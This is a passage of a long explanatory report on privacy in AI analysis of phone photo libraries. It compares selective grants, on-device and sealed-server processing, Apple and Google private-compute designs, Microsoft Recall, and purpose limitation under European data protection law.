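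Stricter limits could therefore reduce the number of companies that see an owner's photos but unintentionally lead the owner to share the whole library with the phone maker. An owner who finds that a rival's assistant works badly with 12 photos might switch to the phone maker's, which can read all 700.

### Finer grants

Many kinds of access are possible between a few hand-picked photos and everything, although the objection about search assumes that the owner has to choose one or the other. Some of these already exist, at least for other purposes, while others are only proposals.

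| Limit | What the software would receive | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected photos | The photos the owner picks | Exists on iPhone and Android |
| Media type | Only photos, or only videos | Exists on Android |
| Album | One album, including later additions | Exists for sharing with people; a proposal for apps |
| Period | Photos taken between two dates | Proposal |
| No location | Photos without their recorded place | Exists on Android; on iPhone, when the owner shares a photo |
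| No faces | Photos with the faces obscured | Proposal |
| Search results only | Photos that match a request | Exists when the owner searches in a picker; a proposal for assistants |
| Labels only | Captions or tags without pictures | Proposal |
| Edited photos | Photos with revealing details changed | Research systems |

**Albums and dates.** Apple's iOS 27 lets an owner set an album shared with other people to expire after 30 days and see a log of recent activity in it, according to MacRumors' *What's New in the iOS 27 Photos App*. A similar limit for software might let an AI assistant read one holiday album for a month. Limiting access by photo date would take less work because the owner wouldn't have to sort photos into albums. It would also let someone leave out the years of a former marriage, which Google's connection to Gemini doesn't allow. Neither limit would work well for finding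 a photo whose date the owner has forgotten.

A photo can reveal where it was taken even after its location data is removed. Jin, Li and Sun (2026), in *VEILLENS*, gave AI models 500 street photos from 18 European cities, with no location data attached. Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 40.2% of them within half a kilometre of where they were taken, and 74.4% within ten kilometres. The pictures came from a car's camera and are full of buildings and signs, so a typical family photo would probably be harder to place. But for photos taken in the street, removing the metadata is weak protection against current models.

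**Photos without faces.** Obscuring faces would help bystanders, who have no say in the owner's other choices. In another test, Jin and colleagues altered the faces of pairs of people and asked models how the two were related, and the models' accuracy fell by more than 92%. But people could not search such photos for a particular person, such as their sister.

The most direct answer to the objection is for the phone to search the whole library itself and give the assistant only the matching photos. If the owner asked for a number plate, the assistant would receive a picture of the minivan and would never see the doctor's letter.

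This approach would depend on accurate search, and the PhotoBench results are discouraging. On average, only about half of the photos that the most precise agent returned for a query were correct, compared with 16% to 41% for the six phone galleries tested. When no photo matched, the best agent recognised this only 35% of the time, while the phone galleries did so 49% to 82% of the time. A results-only grant would therefore give the app many photos that the owner hadn't asked for. The phone could show the owner the results before releasing them, but it would then be working much like a picker.

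According to Android Authority, Android 17 lets an app ask for a single field, such as a phone number, from the contacts the owner selects, instead of the whole record. A similar limit for photos might give an app captions or tags but no images. This could work reasonably well for search. In PhotoBench, the best system that searched captions put 51.7% of the correct photos in its first ten results, compared with 58.0% for the best system that compared images directly.

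However, the privacy gain might be small, because a caption can contain the information the owner wants to protect. "Letter from a cancer clinic, dated 3 May" reveals about as much as a photo of the letter. A vaguer label such as "document" would be safer but much less useful for finding anything.

All these options would make permissions more complicated. Kevin Grant, whom Tsai quotes on the Mac's new settings, doubts that developers will handle every combination of allowed and forbidden items, or that users will understand what each one means. Grant would prefer apps to offer the combinations they need, described in plain terms. For a photo library, that might mean one option for printing a holiday album and another for searching receipts, with the system handling the details.

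### Editing what a photo shows

The owner could also change the part of a photo that gives something away before sharing it, most simply by cropping. Android Authority reported that code in a test version of Android 17 suggests Google is preparing an editor inside the photo picker, where the owner could crop or mark a picture before an app receives it. In the photo of the mug on the desk, the owner could crop out the window and the railway bridge behind it, but only if they realised that the bridge mattered.

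Jin and colleagues built VeilLens to find such clues. The owner first chooses how much the photo may reveal. For location, they might let viewers work out the region but not the city. A vision-language model then lists the details that could support a more precise guess, with a reason for each. Other models mark those details in the image, and the owner accepts or rejects each proposed change. An image generator redraws the accepted areas, keeping harmless features where it can. A stone gate might remain a gate but lose the medieval style that identifies the town. Finally, the first model checks the new picture for remaining clues.

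The researchers tested VeilLens on 1,454 images. On 500 of them, a general score for privacy risk fell by 48.7%, from 0.314 to 0.161. On the European street photos, the share that Gemini 3.1 Pro could place within half a kilometre fell from 40.2% to 14.6%. Although the researchers had set VeilLens to hide the city, Gemini still came within ten kilometres for 36.4% of the edited photos. GPT-Image-2, a general image editor, did nearly as well when told only to protect the location, with 17.4% placed within half a kilometre and 38.2% within ten. The main benefit of VeilLens may be showing owners what is revealing and letting them decide.

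In a small study of 25 participants, people seemed fairly willing to accept the altered pictures. They favoured the protected version in 70.7% of responses, and 13 said they would use the tool in everyday sharing. But a changed background matters more in some photos than in others. An owner might not mind a different bridge in a post for strangers, though few people would want one in their only copy of a family picture.

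VeilLens also needs access to the unedited photo. In the main tests, the researchers used GPT-5 to look for clues, which means sending that photo to a company's server, though they also tried an open model that they ran themselves. Their design assumes that this step happens somewhere the owner can trust.

A more serious limit for AI features is that VeilLens protects one photo at a time. Jin and colleagues assume that someone studying a photo has only that shared image and public information, and they exclude platforms with privileged access. But a backup service or a connected assistant may hold hundreds of other photos from the same person's life. VeilLens might remove the bridge from the picture of the mug, but it may leave the green lanyard in the hall, which looks harmless until someone compares it with the photo from the charity run.

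## The case for keeping the analysis on the device or in a sealed server

Owners would have less reason to choose or edit photos one by one if nobody else could see the photos or what software concluded from them. Software could read all 700 photos, match the green lanyards and work out where the owner works, but only the owner, who already knows this, would see the result. On this view, a permission should limit where the analysis happens and who receives the results, not which photos the software can read.

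The owner keeps the full benefit of the AI feature because it can still use the whole library. PhotoBench showed how much personal search depends on dates, places and faces from the whole library, and selecting only 12 photos removes most of that information. The owner also doesn't have to guess which pictures are revealing. Someone who taps "Allow" without reading gets the same protection as someone who thinks hard about it, which isn't true of a photo picker.

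Apple and Google, which make the two main phone systems, both make this case. Apple lists on-device processing among its privacy principles. For work that needs a server, Google aims to ensure that only the user can access the data, and not even Google can. How close they come depends on the engineering, and there are three main designs.

### Analysis on the phone

In the simplest design, the phone holds both the photos and the models. Apple's Photos app works this way for most of its analysis, and the phone stores the results in a local database that it searches when the owner types "beach". Neither the photo nor the label has to go to Apple. Apple also states that it doesn't use people's photos for research and development.

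Phones have limited storage. Rishi and Mughees (2025), in *Apple's Deployment of Homomorphic Encryption at Scale*, calculated how much phone storage a list of the world's landmarks would need, with one embedding per entry. A list of 5 million entries would take up 1.2 gigabytes, and one of 500 million would take up 120 gigabytes, which is as much as some phones can store in total. The largest AI models don't fit on a phone.

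On-device analysis also protects only what stays on the device. If the owner uses iCloud Photos, Apple's servers hold a copy of the library, and by default Apple holds the encryption keys. A court could order Apple to hand over the doctor's letter from that copy, even though Apple never ran a model on it. Owners can prevent this by turning on Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys only on their own devices.

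### An encrypted question about a landmark

Enhanced Visual Search, which arrived with iOS 18 in 2024, is Apple's answer to the storage problem. The list of landmarks stays on Apple's servers, and the phone asks about one picture at a time in a form that the servers can't read. Suppose the owner once photographed the Chapel Bridge in Lucerne, and the photo has no location. According to Apple, the lookup goes like this:

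1. A model on the phone checks whether any part of the photo might show a landmark.
2. If so, the phone turns that part into an embedding and rounds each number in it to save space.
3. The phone compares the embedding with a short list of cluster centres that it already stores. A cluster is a group of similar entries in Apple's index, and the phone picks the nearest one.
4. The phone encrypts the embedding with a key that never leaves it. It sends the result, together with the number of the cluster, through a relay that another company runs.
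5. Apple's server compares the encrypted embedding with the landmarks in that cluster. It sends back encrypted scores and the names of the candidates.
6. The phone decrypts the scores. A small model picks the best match, helped by any location data on the phone and by how popular each landmark is, and the phone adds "Chapel Bridge" to the photo's metadata.

The fifth step relies on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on numbers it can't read. The score is a dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the results. Say the phone's list is (2, 1), and the server has (3, 1) for the bridge and (1, −2) for a castle. The bridge scores 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 and the castle scores 2×1 + 1×(−2) = 0, so the bridge is the better match. With homomorphic encryption, the server receives only scrambled versions of the 2 and the 1. It can still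 multiply them by its own 3 and 1 and add the products, which gives it a scrambled 7 that only the phone can unscramble. Real embeddings are much longer, but the arithmetic is the same.

The phone has to encrypt the embedding because an embedding is not anonymous. *Wally* (Asi, Boemer and colleagues, 2024), the Apple paper behind the system, cites an attack that recovered up to 92% of the original data from embeddings.

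The server does, however, have to read the cluster number to know where to look, and that number reveals something about the photo. If a cluster consists mostly of old wooden bridges, a request for it suggests a photo of one. Apple could have hidden the number too by making the server search the whole index for every query, so that all queries looked alike, as an earlier system called Tiptoe does. Rishi and Mughees put Tiptoe at 909 queries per second on an index of 3.2 million entries with 10,000 processor cores, with about 17.4 megabytes of traffic per query. Apple's design handled more than 25,000 per second at 0.56 megabytes each. Apple accepted a small leak to make the system practical to run for everyone, then tried to obscure what leaked.

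The relay removes the phone's internet address before the query reaches Apple. The phone also sends fake queries for randomly chosen clusters. Asi and colleagues put the number at one or two for each real query in their tests. The phone sends real and fake queries at random moments, so that a slow connection doesn't reveal who sent them. It also makes new encryption keys for each query, because repeated keys would show that two queries came from the same phone. The server ends up with a count of requests for each cluster from many unnamed phones, including some fake requests.

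Differential privacy is the mathematical standard for how much such a count can reveal about one person. Take two situations that are identical except for one person's data, X and X′, and let M be what the server sees. The system is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any set S of possible observations,

Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ.

With a small ε, the server receives nearly the same data either way. Apple gives ε = 0.8 for a user's photo library, and e^0.8 is about 2.2. So if an Apple employee thought there was a 1% chance that a person had photos of Lucerne, everything the server received could raise that estimate to about 2.2%, leaving aside the small allowance δ. With the stricter ε = 0.1 that Asi and colleagues used, it could rise only to 1.1%.

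These numbers are good, but some questions remain. Apple's article gives δ as one in a million, while Apple engineers Rishi and Mughees gave one in a billion in March 2025. Privacy losses also add up when a phone takes part in many batches of queries, and the article doesn't specify the period that the figure of 0.8 covers. The proof assumes that Apple's server follows the protocol and that Apple and the relay company don't pool what they know. If the two companies did, they could connect a cluster number to an internet address, but they still couldn't read the embedding.

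### The argument about the default

Apple turned on Enhanced Visual Search for everyone. Few people noticed until late December 2024, when the software developer Jeff Johnson wrote about it. iClarified reported that Johnson could find only two Apple documents that mentioned the feature, a legal note and a post on Apple's machine learning research site. PhoneArena's *What's happening on your iPhone might not be staying on your iPhone* also said Apple had introduced it silently.

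Johnson objected that Apple had decided for the owners that their phones would send out something computed from their photos, however well disguised, but didn't claim to have broken the encryption. For Johnson, computing is private when it happens entirely on one's own machine, and most people can't judge whether a cryptographic scheme is as good as its maker believes. The timing made it worse, because the phone looks up landmarks in the background so that the labels are ready when the owner searches. People who found the switch in December could stop further queries, but their phones might have been sending them for months.

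The technical reply is that owners had very little to consent to. Apple's *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos* states that the company can't decrypt the query or the result, doesn't store the query after answering it, and can't link it to an account or device. A prompt wouldn't have helped owners much either, since those who can't evaluate homomorphic encryption couldn't have made an informed choice from a dialog box. There is also a privacy argument for turning the feature on by default. In the design by Asi and colleagues, each phone needs to send fewer fake queries as more phones take part, so users' privacy would have been harder to protect if only a few people had turned the feature on.

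The reply is convincing on what Apple can learn, and the feature seems to expose far less than an ordinary cloud backup does. But it doesn't really address Johnson's objection, which was about who decides. Apple makes every other company ask before its app may read a single photo, whatever that company plans to do with it. Apple could have asked too, perhaps the first time an owner searched for a landmark, which would have added one tap and some delay while the phone processed the photos.

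### Servers that the operator can't read

Homomorphic encryption works for comparing lists of numbers, but not for running a large AI model. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap between a modern model and the simple tasks such methods can manage at a factor of millions to billions. For a large model to answer a question about a photo, some computer has to process the photo unencrypted. Apple and Google have therefore each built sealed servers, designed so that the operator can't read the data and outsiders can check this to some degree.

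Sealed servers depend on attestation. A chip in the server signs a statement of exactly which software the server is running. The phone, or a system it trusts, checks the statement against a list of approved software, and the server can decrypt the request only if the check succeeds. If a rogue administrator installs a modified program, the statement changes, the check fails, and the server can't decrypt the data.

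Apple introduced its version, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone, and promised that only the user would be able to access the data. The design has five requirements. The server must not keep data after it has answered. Technical barriers, rather than company policy, must enforce the guarantees. No administrator may have backdoor access to a running server. An attacker must not be able to direct a particular person's requests to a compromised machine. Outsiders must be able to verify all this, so Apple publishes the server software and a log of approved versions, and lets anyone run a test copy on a Mac.

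The system has grown since then. The contents page of Apple's security guide, which ConductAtlas recorded in July 2026, lists a service for looking up things in pictures, another for decoding images and video, and an agent for longer conversations that keeps limited information between requests. Keeping some information is hard to avoid in a conversation, but it is a weaker guarantee than deleting everything after each answer.

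In June 2026 Apple also began running some of this work in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the five requirements are unchanged and that Apple still controls the software. For parts that could leak data if compromised, the attestation relies on chips from at least two independent makers. Apple said it would phase in the protections over the summer preview, so early users didn't yet have all of them.

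Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. It was first used on Pixel phones to improve the suggestions of an assistant called Magic Cue and to help the Recorder app summarise transcripts in more languages, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*. Anderson and colleagues, of the security company NCC Group, describe the route a request takes. The phone first uses a built-in certificate to prove it is genuine. A Google server then signs a token for it without seeing the token's final form, as one might sign a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The phone shows the token to a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, which passes the encrypted request on. Google can therefore tell that a request comes from a real phone, but not which one. Inside Google, the request passes through a chain of enclaves, which are parts of a processor that even the machine's administrator can't look into,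 before reaching Google's AI chips. The answer goes through a content filter on its way back.

| | Private Cloud Compute (Apple) | Private AI Compute (Google) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | June 2024 | November 2025 |
| Hardware | Apple's own, and since June 2026 also NVIDIA and Intel chips at Google | Google's AI chips, with AMD processors for the enclaves |
| Who hides the phone's address | An outside relay | Cloudflare or Fastly |
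| What outsiders could check at first | Published software, some source code, a test copy to attack | Fingerprints of the software, with deeper checks only for auditors Google let in |
| Notable weakness found | Files that attestation didn't cover could redirect logs | Timing could link a request to a person |

### What outsiders have found

NCC Group spent 100 person-days on Google's system between April and September 2025, at Google's request. It reported 11 findings, three of medium risk and none higher. The most important finding for privacy involves timing. If only one person is using the system at a given moment, Google can tell whose request it is by matching the phone's identity check with the request that follows. Someone who regularly sends unusually large files might also stand out. *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (The Hacker News, 2025) reported that NCC Group thought this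 would be hard to exploit, and that Google replied that so many people use the system at once that their traffic hides any one of them.

Google uses one central system to determine which servers count as genuine. Anderson and colleagues conclude that Google as a company could have that system approve a modified server that copied people's data elsewhere. They regard this risk as unavoidable, because whoever builds the hardware can always build in a way to extract data, and they knew of no commercially reasonable protection that Google had left out. They thought users had strong protection against dishonest employees, but not against the company itself.

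At the time of the review, outsiders could not have detected a secret change to the server software on their own, because only Google and auditors to whom it gave internal access could verify what the servers were running. NCC Group had to watch some tests over a shared screen, and its review did not cover the platform that the enclaves run on. Google said that later releases would let experts inspect the attestation evidence, which would make secret changes much riskier for the company.

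Apple gave outsiders more to inspect, and a researcher at Sentry Security who goes by Drinor found that a program that prepares each server at start-up didn't check file paths properly. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* describes how Drinor built an archive that looked legitimate but left extra files on the server, where they survived the restart. One of these files sent the server's logs to a computer that Drinor controlled. The logs showed which app had made a request, the type of task and the length of the prompt, though the report doesn't list any prompts or answers among the exposed data.

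The flaw also undermined attestation, which checked the installed software but not the files that could change its behaviour, so a tampered server looked identical to a clean one. Two years earlier, Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) had raised a related problem, agreeing with Apple that it is hard to show outsiders what an AI system is doing while it runs. The security company had demonstrated an attack that swaps a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) as a program loads them.

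Drinor tested the attack only on Apple's research copy, and an attacker would have needed a privileged position on the network to use it against a real server. Apple fixed the flaw and paid $150,000. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), rates it 6.5 out of 10. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit, but describes it as covering the controls for setting up the servers, a narrow part of the system. Drinor's discovery is probably better evidence that outside checking works, though it is also evidence that the servers weren't fully sealed while the flaw existed.

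Most of the AI features that read photo libraries today don't have these protections. Google's description of Gemini in Google Photos doesn't mention Private AI Compute, and it allows for human review in some cases, which a sealed server is meant to prevent. An owner who has heard that Google can't see data in its private cloud could easily assume that this applies to Ask Photos.

### Which harms remain

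The designs do well against the dangers people usually associate with the cloud. They do little about dangers that begin on the owner's side.

| Harm | On the phone | Encrypted query | Sealed server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff read the photos | No copy to read | Staff see only cluster numbers and unreadable data | Blocked for single employees, but not for the company acting as a whole |
| Hackers break into the server | Nothing there | Very little there | Only requests in progress at risk |
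| A court or agency makes demands | The company holds nothing, unless there is a backup | Nothing readable to hand over | No stored requests, but a demand to change the system is conceivable |
| Someone picks up the unlocked phone | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Other software reads the results | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| The results steer what the owner sees | Remains | Remains | Remains |

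Demands on the company for user data are the hardest to judge. Google and its relay company could work together to unmask a user of Google's system. Anderson and colleagues thought this would most plausibly happen under legal compulsion, such as a court order, but they expected that Google's planned attestation would probably make it detectable even then. A company that doesn't hold the data can't hand it over, which is the main advantage of on-device processing over a sealed server.

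Even if nothing leaves the phone, analysis makes a photo library more dangerous to its owner, because anyone who can unlock the phone can search it. Suppose a jealous partner knows the passcode. Without analysis, the partner would have to scroll through 700 photos to find a doctor's letter. Once the phone has read the text in every picture, the partner can type the name of a clinic and find the letter in a second. The face groups would show just as quickly who else appears in the owner's photos, and how often.

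Other software on the device can also get at the results of the analysis. On an iPhone, the sandbox keeps apps out of the database that Photos has built, although an app with full library access can analyse the pictures itself. A Mac offers less protection, because an agent with Full Disk Access can open the photo library folder, which contains the names and labels as well as the pictures.

A profile may also affect the owner even if nobody else has read it. The Photos app already chooses which pictures to feature and suggests people to send them to. This is mostly pleasant, but it sometimes brings up pictures of an ex-husband. A shopping app could go further by downloading 50 advertisements and having a model on the phone use the photo library to choose which to show. If the model chose an advertisement for prams, the shop wouldn't know why until the owner tapped on it.

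### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft's Recall is the clearest case of a local record that became a risk in itself. Announced in May 2024 for new Windows laptops, it saved a snapshot of the screen every few seconds. Models on the laptop read the text in the snapshots so that the owner could later search for anything they had seen. Microsoft emphasised that the snapshots never left the machine and that the company couldn't see them. Recall would have been close to ideal if the place of processing were all that mattered.

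Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who had worked at Microsoft, tried an early version of Recall and reported that it kept the text from its snapshots in an ordinary database file with no encryption of its own. The laptop's disk encryption didn't help, because Windows unlocks the disk when the owner logs in, which is when malicious software usually runs. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a small program called TotalRecall that copied the database and searched it. Instead of waiting for the owner to open a bank statement, a thief could now take a record of everything the owner had looked at for weeks, already converted to text.

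Microsoft postponed the release of Recall and redesigned it so that it stays off unless the owner turns it on. The laptop now encrypts the snapshots with keys that its security chip protects, and decrypts them only inside an enclave after the owner has confirmed their presence, normally with a face or fingerprint scan. A filter is meant to leave out passwords and card numbers, and owners can exclude particular apps and websites or remove Recall altogether. Microsoft released this version in April 2025.

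Both versions of Recall did their analysis on the user's computer. They differed in who else on that computer could open the results and in whether the owner had wanted a record. Phones start from a better position than Recall did because their sandboxes keep apps out of one another's databases. But a gallery app that reads every screenshot builds quite a similar record, only more slowly.

The messaging app Signal still objected to Recall after the redesign. In May 2025 it began blocking screenshots of its Windows version by default, so that Recall couldn't keep copies of private chats. Someone who sends a message set to disappear after a day hasn't agreed to let the recipient's laptop store a picture of it. Bystanders in a photo library haven't been asked for their consent either. On-device analysis keeps their faces from the phone's maker, but the owner's phone still sorts, names and indexes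 them.

### A conclusion that leaves without its photo

All three designs assume that the results go only to the owner. Apple wrote its Photos app to meet this condition, but the phone's permission system doesn't require third-party apps to do the same. Radway and colleagues note that an app with permission to read photos can feed them to a language model on a server or on the phone itself.

Suppose the owner of the 700 photos installs a collage app and gives it full access to the library. The app includes a small vision-language model that runs on the phone. The model searches the library and finds a blurry ultrasound picture, a receipt for folic acid and a screenshot of an appointment at a maternity clinic. It writes "probably pregnant", and the app sends those two words to its maker.

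The maker could truthfully advertise that the app analyses photos only on the device and never uploads them. The message it sends instead is 17 characters long, while a single photo can take up several million. Someone monitoring the phone's network traffic would be unlikely to notice the message, and couldn't read it if the app encrypted it. The owner would see no prompt, because they have already given the app access to their photos, and neither iOS nor Android shows another prompt before an app sends something over the internet. Yet the most sensitive fact in the library is now on a company's server, where it can be sold or leaked. Keeping the ultrasound picture on the phone does little to protect someone who hasn't told their employer or family about the pregnancy. The conclusion might also be wrong, for example if the pictures came from a sister, and the company would have no photo to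 check it against.

Limited access would have prevented this if the 12 selected photos were harmless, so here restricting which photos the feature can read works better than restricting where it analyzes them. A promise of on-device processing protects the owner only if it covers the output as well as the input.

App stores require developers to fill in privacy labels, short summaries of the data an app collects. Under Apple's instructions, a developer doesn't have to declare data that the app processes only on the device, but has to consider separately anything the app derives from that data and sends off the device. Apple's "Sensitive Info" category includes pregnancy, so the collage app's maker should declare that it collects sensitive information, though it wouldn't have to declare photos. An owner who read the label would learn that the app collects sensitive information, but not what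 that information is or that it came from the photo library.

The maker could also use an exception in Apple's definition, under which a developer "collects" data only if it can access the data for longer than it needs to answer the request. If the server used the two words to pick an advertisement and deleted them at once, the maker could leave them off the label. Google Play's similar rules exempt data that never leaves the device, count what an app sends as collected, and include a category for health information. If a server only handles the data briefly in memory, the developer must report it to Google, but the store page doesn't have to show it. Unlike Apple's definitions, Google's don't explicitly cover derived results, though "probably pregnant" would seem to be health information however the app arrived at it. The classification would be less clear if the app sent "segment 14" and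 kept the meaning of the number on its server. Both stores depend on developers to fill in the labels honestly.

Besides asking for a declaration, an operating system could let a model read the whole library on the condition that the model has no internet connection and can only display its results on the screen. Google has built something like this for certain Android features, which run in an isolated area called Private Compute Core and have no direct network access. Extending it to third-party apps would stop the collage app from reporting a pregnancy. It would also stop many useful apps from working, since an assistant that reads a restaurant's name from a photo usually has to send that name somewhere to book a table. The phone can't determine from the words alone whether the app is sending them for the owner's purposes or the developer's, and the legal status of analysis on the device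 may depend on the same distinction.

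## The case for granting access by purpose

A permission can limit which photos an app reads, or where it analyses them, without specifying who the analysis is for. People who favour granting access by purpose want the permission to state what the software may infer from the photos and what a company may do with those inferences.

Suppose one of the 700 photos shows the owner's daughter blowing out candles in the kitchen. A birthday collage needs the cake and the faces, but an advertiser could run a model on the same file to estimate the family's income from the oven, the worktop and the view through the window. A photo picker wouldn't prevent this, because the owner wants the collage app to have the photo. On-device processing wouldn't help if the estimate leaves the phone. A grant limited to making collages would rule out the estimate, even if later models could infer more from the same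 details.

Granting access by purpose might also let owners share more. Someone might be willing to let an assistant search all 700 photos for a number plate if the same grant barred the assistant from drawing conclusions about the family's money or health.

Data protection regulators favor granting access by purpose, largely because European law already regulates personal data that way. Some security researchers, including Radway and colleagues, want phones to base permissions more on purpose too.

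### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, covers most of what companies do with information about identifiable people. Two of its principles are directly relevant to photo libraries.

The first is purpose limitation, which requires a company to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not to use the data in ways incompatible with them. To use the data for something new without asking for consent, the company generally has to consider how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards exist. Making small preview images is closely linked to backup, but almost every factor would weigh against a backup service estimating its customers'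 incomes for advertisers.

The second principle, data minimisation, limits the data to what the purpose requires, so nobody can apply it until the purpose is defined. For example, a backup needs all 700 photos, but a birthday collage needs far fewer.

A company also needs a legal basis for each purpose, and consent is only one of several. Under the *Recommendation on mobile applications* (2025) from France's data protection authority, the CNIL, a company can rely on its contract with the user only if it couldn't provide the main service without the data and has no workable, less intrusive alternative. It can sometimes rely on its own "legitimate interest", but the CNIL repeats an older warning from European regulators that this would be hard to justify for intrusive profiling in marketing.

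When a company relies on consent, that consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous. For photos, the most important of these requirements is that consent be specific. An owner who agrees to the use of their photos for collages hasn't agreed to their use for advertising, and an app that uses photos for both must let the owner accept one and refuse the other.

The GDPR has stricter rules for "special categories" of data, usually called sensitive data. These include data about health, sex life and sexual orientation, data revealing ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or trade union membership, and biometric data used to identify someone. Companies may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. These rules cover an inference that someone is probably pregnant. Income and employer are not on the list, so an estimate of a family's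 income from a photo of their kitchen gets only the GDPR's ordinary protection.

### When ordinary data reveal sensitive facts

Photos in a library are rarely labeled as sensitive, so it matters whether the stricter rules cover facts that have to be inferred. The leading judgment is *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts.

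The case came from Lithuania, where the head of an organisation that received public money had failed to file a declaration of private interests. Lithuanian law required an ethics commission to publish most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. Anyone who reads the two names together can often deduce both people's sexual orientation, even though neither name is sensitive in itself.

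The GDPR's prohibition covers data "revealing" some things, such as political opinions, and data "concerning" others, such as health and sexual orientation. The court accepted that "revealing" naturally includes facts that a reader deduces, while "concerning" seems to require a more direct link. Read literally, the GDPR would therefore protect a deduced political opinion but not a deduced sexual orientation.

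The CJEU rejected that distinction for two reasons. Elsewhere the GDPR defines data "concerning" health as data that "reveal" a person's state of health, so the two words can't be firmly separated. The regulation is also meant to provide a high level of protection, and its stricter rules would lose much of their effect if they excluded facts that can be inferred in one step. The court concluded that publishing the names counted as processing sensitive data.

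That reasoning fits a photo library very well, since holiday pictures of the same two men over ten years reveal as much as two names in a declaration. But the court's formal answer was narrower than its reasoning. The answer mentions only sexual orientation, although the Lithuanian court had also asked about political opinions and union membership. It also concerns a public authority putting data on a website for a potentially unlimited number of readers, which differs from a backup service that shows the pictures to nobody.

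Lawyers have nevertheless read the judgment broadly. In *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, the law firm Matheson interprets it as covering any personal data liable to reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. Under that reading, nearly every photo library would be sensitive data, since most contain photos of a wedding, a place of worship or a hospital bed.

Recital 51 in the GDPR's preamble, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, states that companies' handling of photographs "should not systematically be considered" processing of sensitive data, because a photo counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that can uniquely identify a person. Recitals help courts interpret the regulation but are not binding on their own.

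The two texts conflict less than they appear to. The recital explains why a picture of a face is not automatically biometric data. It doesn't address a picture of a doctor's letter, whose words are about health, and "not systematically" allows for some photos to be sensitive. A sensible reading would separate storage from analysis, so that keeping the candle photo on a server wouldn't trigger the stricter rules, but running a model to find out who in the family is ill would.

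Later case law makes that line harder to defend. In a 2023 judgment about Meta, case C-252/21, the same court held that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is wrong and even if the company wasn't trying to obtain it. A company therefore couldn't defend a guess about pregnancy on the grounds that it was wrong. The court added that if a company collects data in bulk and can't separate the items when it collects them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. An app that uploads all 700 photos at once, including the doctor's letter, looks close to that description. However, the case was about visits to websites and apps, and a court could still give recital 51 more weight for photographs.

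A cautious company would ask for explicit consent before letting a model analyse a whole photo library. That consent would cover the owner but not the other people in the pictures.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A leaked draft would have limited the stricter rules to data that reveal sensitive facts directly, which could have reversed all this. The Commission dropped that change from the published text, so the reasoning in C-184/20 would survive. But the published text would add an exception for sensitive data that remain in the development or operation of an AI system despite the company's efforts to keep them out. A company that found such data would have to remove them or, if that took disproportionate effort, stop them from affecting the system's output. This might excuse a photo assistant that came across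 the doctor's letter while looking for a number plate, but it wouldn't excuse one that added the appointment to a profile.

### A permission is not consent

CNIL distinguishes permissions, which are technical measures that allow or block access to data on a phone, from legal consent, which is agreement to a purpose. Tapping "Allow" on a permission prompt can look like consent, but the prompt often gives too little information about purposes for the tap to count.

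An app that needs consent usually has to show its own window before or after the phone's permission prompt. CNIL lets the developer choose the order, but warns that if the owner agrees to a purpose in one window and refuses it in the other, the company can't treat the answer as consent. Facebook already uses both windows for its camera roll suggestions.

The phone's prompt can serve as consent only when the permission covers one operation, one purpose and one recipient of the data. The prompt also has to state that purpose, link to the full legal information and explain how to withdraw consent. An app that only makes collages could meet these conditions, but a connection that lets Gemini answer any question from the whole library almost certainly couldn't.

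*Do App Permissions Satisfy Requirements for Valid Consent* (2025), by the law firm Fox Rothschild, argues that the same logic applies to US state privacy laws, for example when a company needs consent to use biometric data. A company that can't edit the text of the phone's prompt may need its own extra notice.

CNIL also gives developers a procedure for choosing permissions, which starts from the purpose:

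1. Identify the purpose and the data it needs.
2. Among the permissions that would supply those data, choose the one that collects the least besides.
3. If the app can work without the data, make access optional.
4. If there is another way to get the information, such as typing it in, offer that too.
5. If the phone can do the processing, do it there.
6. Otherwise, reduce what leaves the phone and obtain consent where the law requires it.

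Granting photo access by purpose means an app should let people select individual pictures unless it needs the whole library. It should delete the time and location from images if it doesn't need them, and offer cropping or blurring tools if it doesn't need the entire picture. Any backup to a server should be optional and off by default.

The CNIL also wants developers to tell people whether a permission's purpose is to make the app work, add a convenience for the user, or benefit the company or a third party, as advertising does. The owner of the candle photo would then know that one request was for the collage and another was to make money for the company or a third party.

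### What the CNIL asks of phone makers

Apple and Google decide how detailed a phone's permissions can be, so the CNIL also makes recommendations to them. It wants owners to be able to limit how precise the data are, how much material each permission covers, and how long the permission lasts. For stored files, it recommends granting access by file or folder instead of using one permission for everything.

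Phones already do some of this for photos. The time limit would be newer, since an iPhone owner can share their location once but can't give an app access to the photo library for just an afternoon. CNIL also suggests that phones keep a history of what apps have accessed, cancel permissions for unused apps, and repeat requests for intrusive permissions at intervals the owner can set. An app shouldn't automatically share its access with the outside code built into it, which often comes from advertising companies.

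The CNIL's position is also relevant to the complaint that phone makers exempt themselves. The regulator wants operating systems to request permission whether or not the law requires consent for that particular access, and to present permissions the same way for the maker's own apps as for others. Apple's gallery reads the whole library without a prompt, so it doesn't meet this standard.

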